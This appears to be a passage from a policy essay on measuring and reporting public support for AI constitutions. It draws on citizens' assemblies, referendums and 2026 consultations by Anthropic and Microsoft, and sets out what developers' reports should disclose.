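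Even a sound inference concerns what people would think after deliberating, and most people will never deliberate about the rule. Suppose that support is 76% among people who have done so and 58% among people who have not. If one adult in ten goes through something similar, support in the country is

0.1 × 76 + 0.9 × 58 ≈ 60%.

The developer can say that about three-quarters of adults would accept the rule after informed discussion. It cannot say that three-quarters support it now.

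### When voters who have not deliberated decide

Several governments have asked the whole electorate to vote on a question that a small group of citizens had already studied. The results give some idea of how far the electorate's views can differ from the group's.

| Question | Support in the deliberating body | Support among voters |
|---|---|---|
| New voting system, British Columbia, 2005 | 95% | 57.7% |
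| The same system, 2009 | 95% (the same vote) | 39.1% |
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland, 2015 | 79% | 62.1% |
| Abortion, Ireland, 2018 | 64% | 66.4% |
| Longer minimum sentences, Oregon, 2010 | 13% | 57% |
| Medical marijuana dispensaries, Oregon, 2010 | 54% | 44% |

In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly of 160 randomly selected people and a chair spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems, then recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. The government had promised a referendum and required 60% support. In 2005, the proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but fell just over two points short overall. It lost heavily in a second referendum in 2009, after publicly funded campaigns on both sides. This time voters chose between the new system and the existing one, instead of voting yes or no on the assembly's recommendation. Both referendums were about the same proposal, so the assembly's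 vote could not have predicted both results.

The Irish referendum results were closer to what the deliberating groups had backed. A convention of citizens and politicians backed same-sex marriage, and a later assembly of citizens backed abortion without restriction as to reason, though the 2018 referendum asked a slightly different question, whether to remove the constitutional ban. Irish voters had argued about both subjects for years, so their raw opinions may already have been close to considered ones, whereas few people in British Columbia had thought much about how votes become seats. Rules for chatbots are probably more like the voting system than abortion in this respect, so a developer should probably expect a large gap between raw and considered opinion.

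Irish voters have also rejected proposals that began in a citizens' assembly. In March 2024, 67.7% voted against an amendment on family and 73.9% against one on care. The assembly had recommended changes on both subjects, but the government wrote its own wording. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, while the amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support it. The defeat therefore does not show how voters would have judged the assembly's own text. Similarly, support for an assembly's recommendation would not be evidence of support for a developer's rewrite of it.

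In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters spend several days studying a measure already on the ballot, rather than proposing one, and the state prints their statement in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. In 2010, the electorate disagreed with the majority of the panel on both measures in the table. Many voters may not have read the statements. In an experiment by the deliberation researcher John Gastil and his colleagues, Oregon voters who were shown the statement on sentencing became less likely to support the measure.

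These votes show that support among deliberators is not a safe predictor of an ordinary vote. They don't disprove the claim that the public would have agreed with the deliberators under the same conditions, because most voters never had those conditions.

A developer can measure how far the deliberators' views persuade people who did not take part. It would show the principle to a new sample and give a random half of them an additional page from the deliberators, with their vote and the main reasons on each side. In an invented example, if support is 58% without the page, 64% with it and 76% among the deliberators, the page closes a third of the gap. The rest may depend on the discussion itself, or on the extra time and attention the deliberators gave the principle.

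### Who may decide

A developer can reasonably argue that it needs no mandate to set an assistant's tone of voice, since a company can decide how its product behaves and customers who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. That argument is less convincing for the political principle, which affects candidates and voters who never chose the product.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that publishing its rules does not make a company accountable to the people those rules govern. In his view, no democratic body has the authority to choose the principles, and a thorough corporate text can make this worse by appearing to settle questions that should stay open. Under his "public constitutional AI", the public would take part directly in drafting the documents that govern training. He also suggests that public bodies could interpret the principles through concrete cases,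 and that regulators could require developers of frontier models to train on them. A developer's poll could inform these institutions but could not replace them.

The Collective Constitutional AI experiment included no organised discussion and no vote on the final wording. It therefore provides little evidence of what the democratic drafting Abiri wants would produce, though he treats it as proof that democratic input works.

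The political scientist Hélène Landemore argues in a podcast that randomly selected citizens should have a direct role in deciding AI's purpose and limits, rather than leaving those decisions solely to elected officials, experts and companies (Landemore, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay she wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. The essay is about how fast companies should develop AI, not about constitutions. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals would slow down if each could trust the others to do so, which requires verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds. The same doubt applies to a developer that pays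 for its own deliberative poll and sets its own threshold.

Giving an assembly real power also has a drawback, because nobody elects its members and voters cannot remove them. British Columbia's arrangement partly avoided this by letting the electorate decide whether to adopt what the assembly put on the ballot.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a narrower power for a People's AI Constitution Council in the United States. One hundred randomly selected citizens would receive a three-month briefing and then serve two-year terms. They would choose three constitutions but not draft any. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public could submit candidates, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. Companies would have to train on one of the three to get federal contracts that require it, but could otherwise ignore them.

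In Frazier's proposal, which he calls a sketch, the council would compare whole texts with serious rivals, which most of the exercises described earlier did not do, and its choice would have consequences. Much would depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that Frazier expects to help compile and vet the briefing. The Center would not choose the constitutions, but it could influence what members knew when they chose. It would also analyse the submissions and could call for a review when AI capabilities change. A council of 100 cannot show precisely what the public would think, so its authority would have to come from the law that created it and from each citizen's equal chance of selection.

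Other people hold that some rules should not depend on a majority. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over collective goals, and on that view 76% support cannot justify a rule that treats a minority as inferior. Companies already put some rules beyond the control of their customers. Under Microsoft's code, for example, neither the businesses that deploy its models nor their users can lift the ban on helping with weapons capable of mass harm. But people also disagree about which rights exist and how far they reach, so somebody has to decide which ones to protect.

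The argument for relying on experts is that the public can be wrong about what a rule will do. An expert may know whether a ban on medical advice would lead to deaths, and a majority that approves the ban without hearing this does not understand what it has approved. But experts have no special authority over how to weigh a voter's convenience against a company's influence on elections. For the political principle, experts could estimate how much recommendations sway votes and leave the public to judge whether that influence is acceptable.

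Critics of consultation ask what would have happened if the public had said no. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein argued in 1969 that consulting people without assuring them of any influence is a form of tokenism. If a developer would have kept its text even after the public rejected it, a favourable result lets the developer claim that the text is popular, but not that the public gave permission to use it. Consultation can still help the developer find mistakes and improve a draft, and the developer can honestly describe it as feedback.

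A developer can partly answer this criticism by promising, before fieldwork, to drop any rule that fails, and by letting an independent body hold and publish the results. It could then claim that the public had a real chance to stop the rule. Even so, people outside the sampled population had no say, and the company could still break its promise. The evidence can give a developer a good reason to choose one rule over another, but the authority to impose that rule on everyone has to come from elsewhere, such as a law or an accountable public body.

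### What Anthropic and Microsoft did in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the January text as the company's own vision for the model's values and behaviour. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that he helped write it. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge, a Vatican official and two people who teach law at Harvard, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity*. One of the two, Jonathan Zittrain, notes Anthropic has been open that the document does not come from the governed, as a legal constitution does.

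Expert reviewers can find gaps and contradictions, but they are not a sample of the public, and none of these accounts describes a public vote. Abiri also points out that Anthropic's constitution does not mention the company's 2023 experiment with public input. He quotes a statement that some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. A developer who claims support for such a text should therefore name the models the claim covers.

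Microsoft consulted more widely on its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a draft for its own MAI models. The work took five to six months, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company spoke to business leaders and to specialists in fields including law, philosophy and linguistics, and held focus groups with members of the public. The examples in the appendix came from Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 model, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

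On 14 September, Microsoft published the draft and invited anyone to comment for six weeks. Unlike Anthropic, it put the text itself before the public, but only for comment. People who answer an open invitation are not a representative sample. Microsoft also mainly asked how to improve the code, for example where the language was too loose to evaluate and how to make "human flourishing" more concrete. It did not announce a vote on whether to adopt the code, and it will decide what to change.

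Microsoft still has time for a proper test. It has not yet trained its models on the code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). It also plans to publish what it learned from the consultation, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Before training begins, Microsoft could ask a new sample of the public whether they endorse the revised text, and report which objections it rejected.

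The Anthropic Public Record had a far larger and better-balanced sample. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June. The sample was weighted to match the US population on age, gender, education, race and state, and the national margin of sampling error was 0.6 points. Respondents chose their main hopes for AI, said which harms worried them, and answered questions about who should govern it.

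The published results include no question about the text of Claude's constitution. Fieldwork ended on 11 December 2025, more than a month before Anthropic released it, so respondents could not have been judging the published document. They also gave raw opinions on broad subjects. For example, 56% worried that people would become unable to think without AI. The constitution seems to address that worry by discouraging Claude from fostering excessive engagement, but someone who fears dependence in general may still object when the assistant declines to do a task for her. The survey did not ask about that.

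Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. People can approve a rule from a company they distrust, so these figures do not show that the public would reject any particular rule. But they make it hard to argue that the public has already left these decisions to the companies.

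Neither company's published account describes a representative sample voting on its finished text, with or without deliberation. OpenAI's collective alignment study did not include such a vote either, and the company reviewed the proposed changes internally.

### What a report should publish

Readers can check a claim of public support only if they can follow the text from its first draft to the version in use. The developer should publish every version, say which people and models wrote or changed each clause, and mark any change made after the vote. It should also name the models trained on the text and any that are exempt.

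The report should include the full briefing, the names of its reviewers and any of their objections that were overruled. If a chatbot answered participants' questions, the developer should publish its instructions and a random sample of conversations, with personal details removed. The report should also print every question and all its answer options in the order participants saw them. The British Columbia ballots show why a summary such as "voters were asked about the new system" is not enough.

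A developer should report how many people were invited, how many attended and how many answered at the end. For each group named in advance, it should give the group's size, the margin of error and the shares who agreed, disagreed, were undecided or had no opinion. The Public Record is a partial model, since Anthropic gives the range of sample sizes and margins of error for its state samples, and includes people who answered "don't know" in its percentages unless it notes otherwise. The developer should also show results from before and after deliberation side by side, along with those from any control group.

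Failed tests matter as much as the successful one. Suppose that true support for a principle is 68% and the developer needs 70%. A random sample of 1,000 will reach 70% by luck about 9% of the time. If the developer runs five such surveys, the chance that at least one reaches it is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%.

A reader who sees only that survey cannot know about the other four. Developers should therefore register each study publicly before it starts and list every result, including those from pilots, discarded wordings and cases where people rejected what the principle requires.

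The report should also say who could veto a clause at each stage, from moderators and outside experts to the company's lawyers and executives, and list the clauses they removed. It should state what the developer had promised to do if the public rejected the principles. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the public chose the rules or approved what was left after others had made the choices.

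Finally, a result needs an expiry date. It should lapse immediately if the developer changes what a principle requires, or if a new model behaves differently on the cases people judged. Opinions also change as people use AI more, so even unchanged principles eventually need a new vote. Frazier's constitutions would stay in place for two years before a new council could keep, amend or replace them, and two years seems a sensible starting point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 75% to 70%, a developer would need about 1,250 people in both the original survey and the repeat.

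For the invented principle, an honest announcement might read:

"In March 2027, 76% of 1,000 adults in Canada accepted this exact wording of the rule after a day of briefing and discussion. Support was at least 66% in each of five regions. In a separate sample that had not deliberated, 58% accepted it. We had promised to drop the rule if it failed, but no outside body could have made us do so. The result applies only to our general assistant in Canada, and it expires in March 2029, or earlier if we change the rule."
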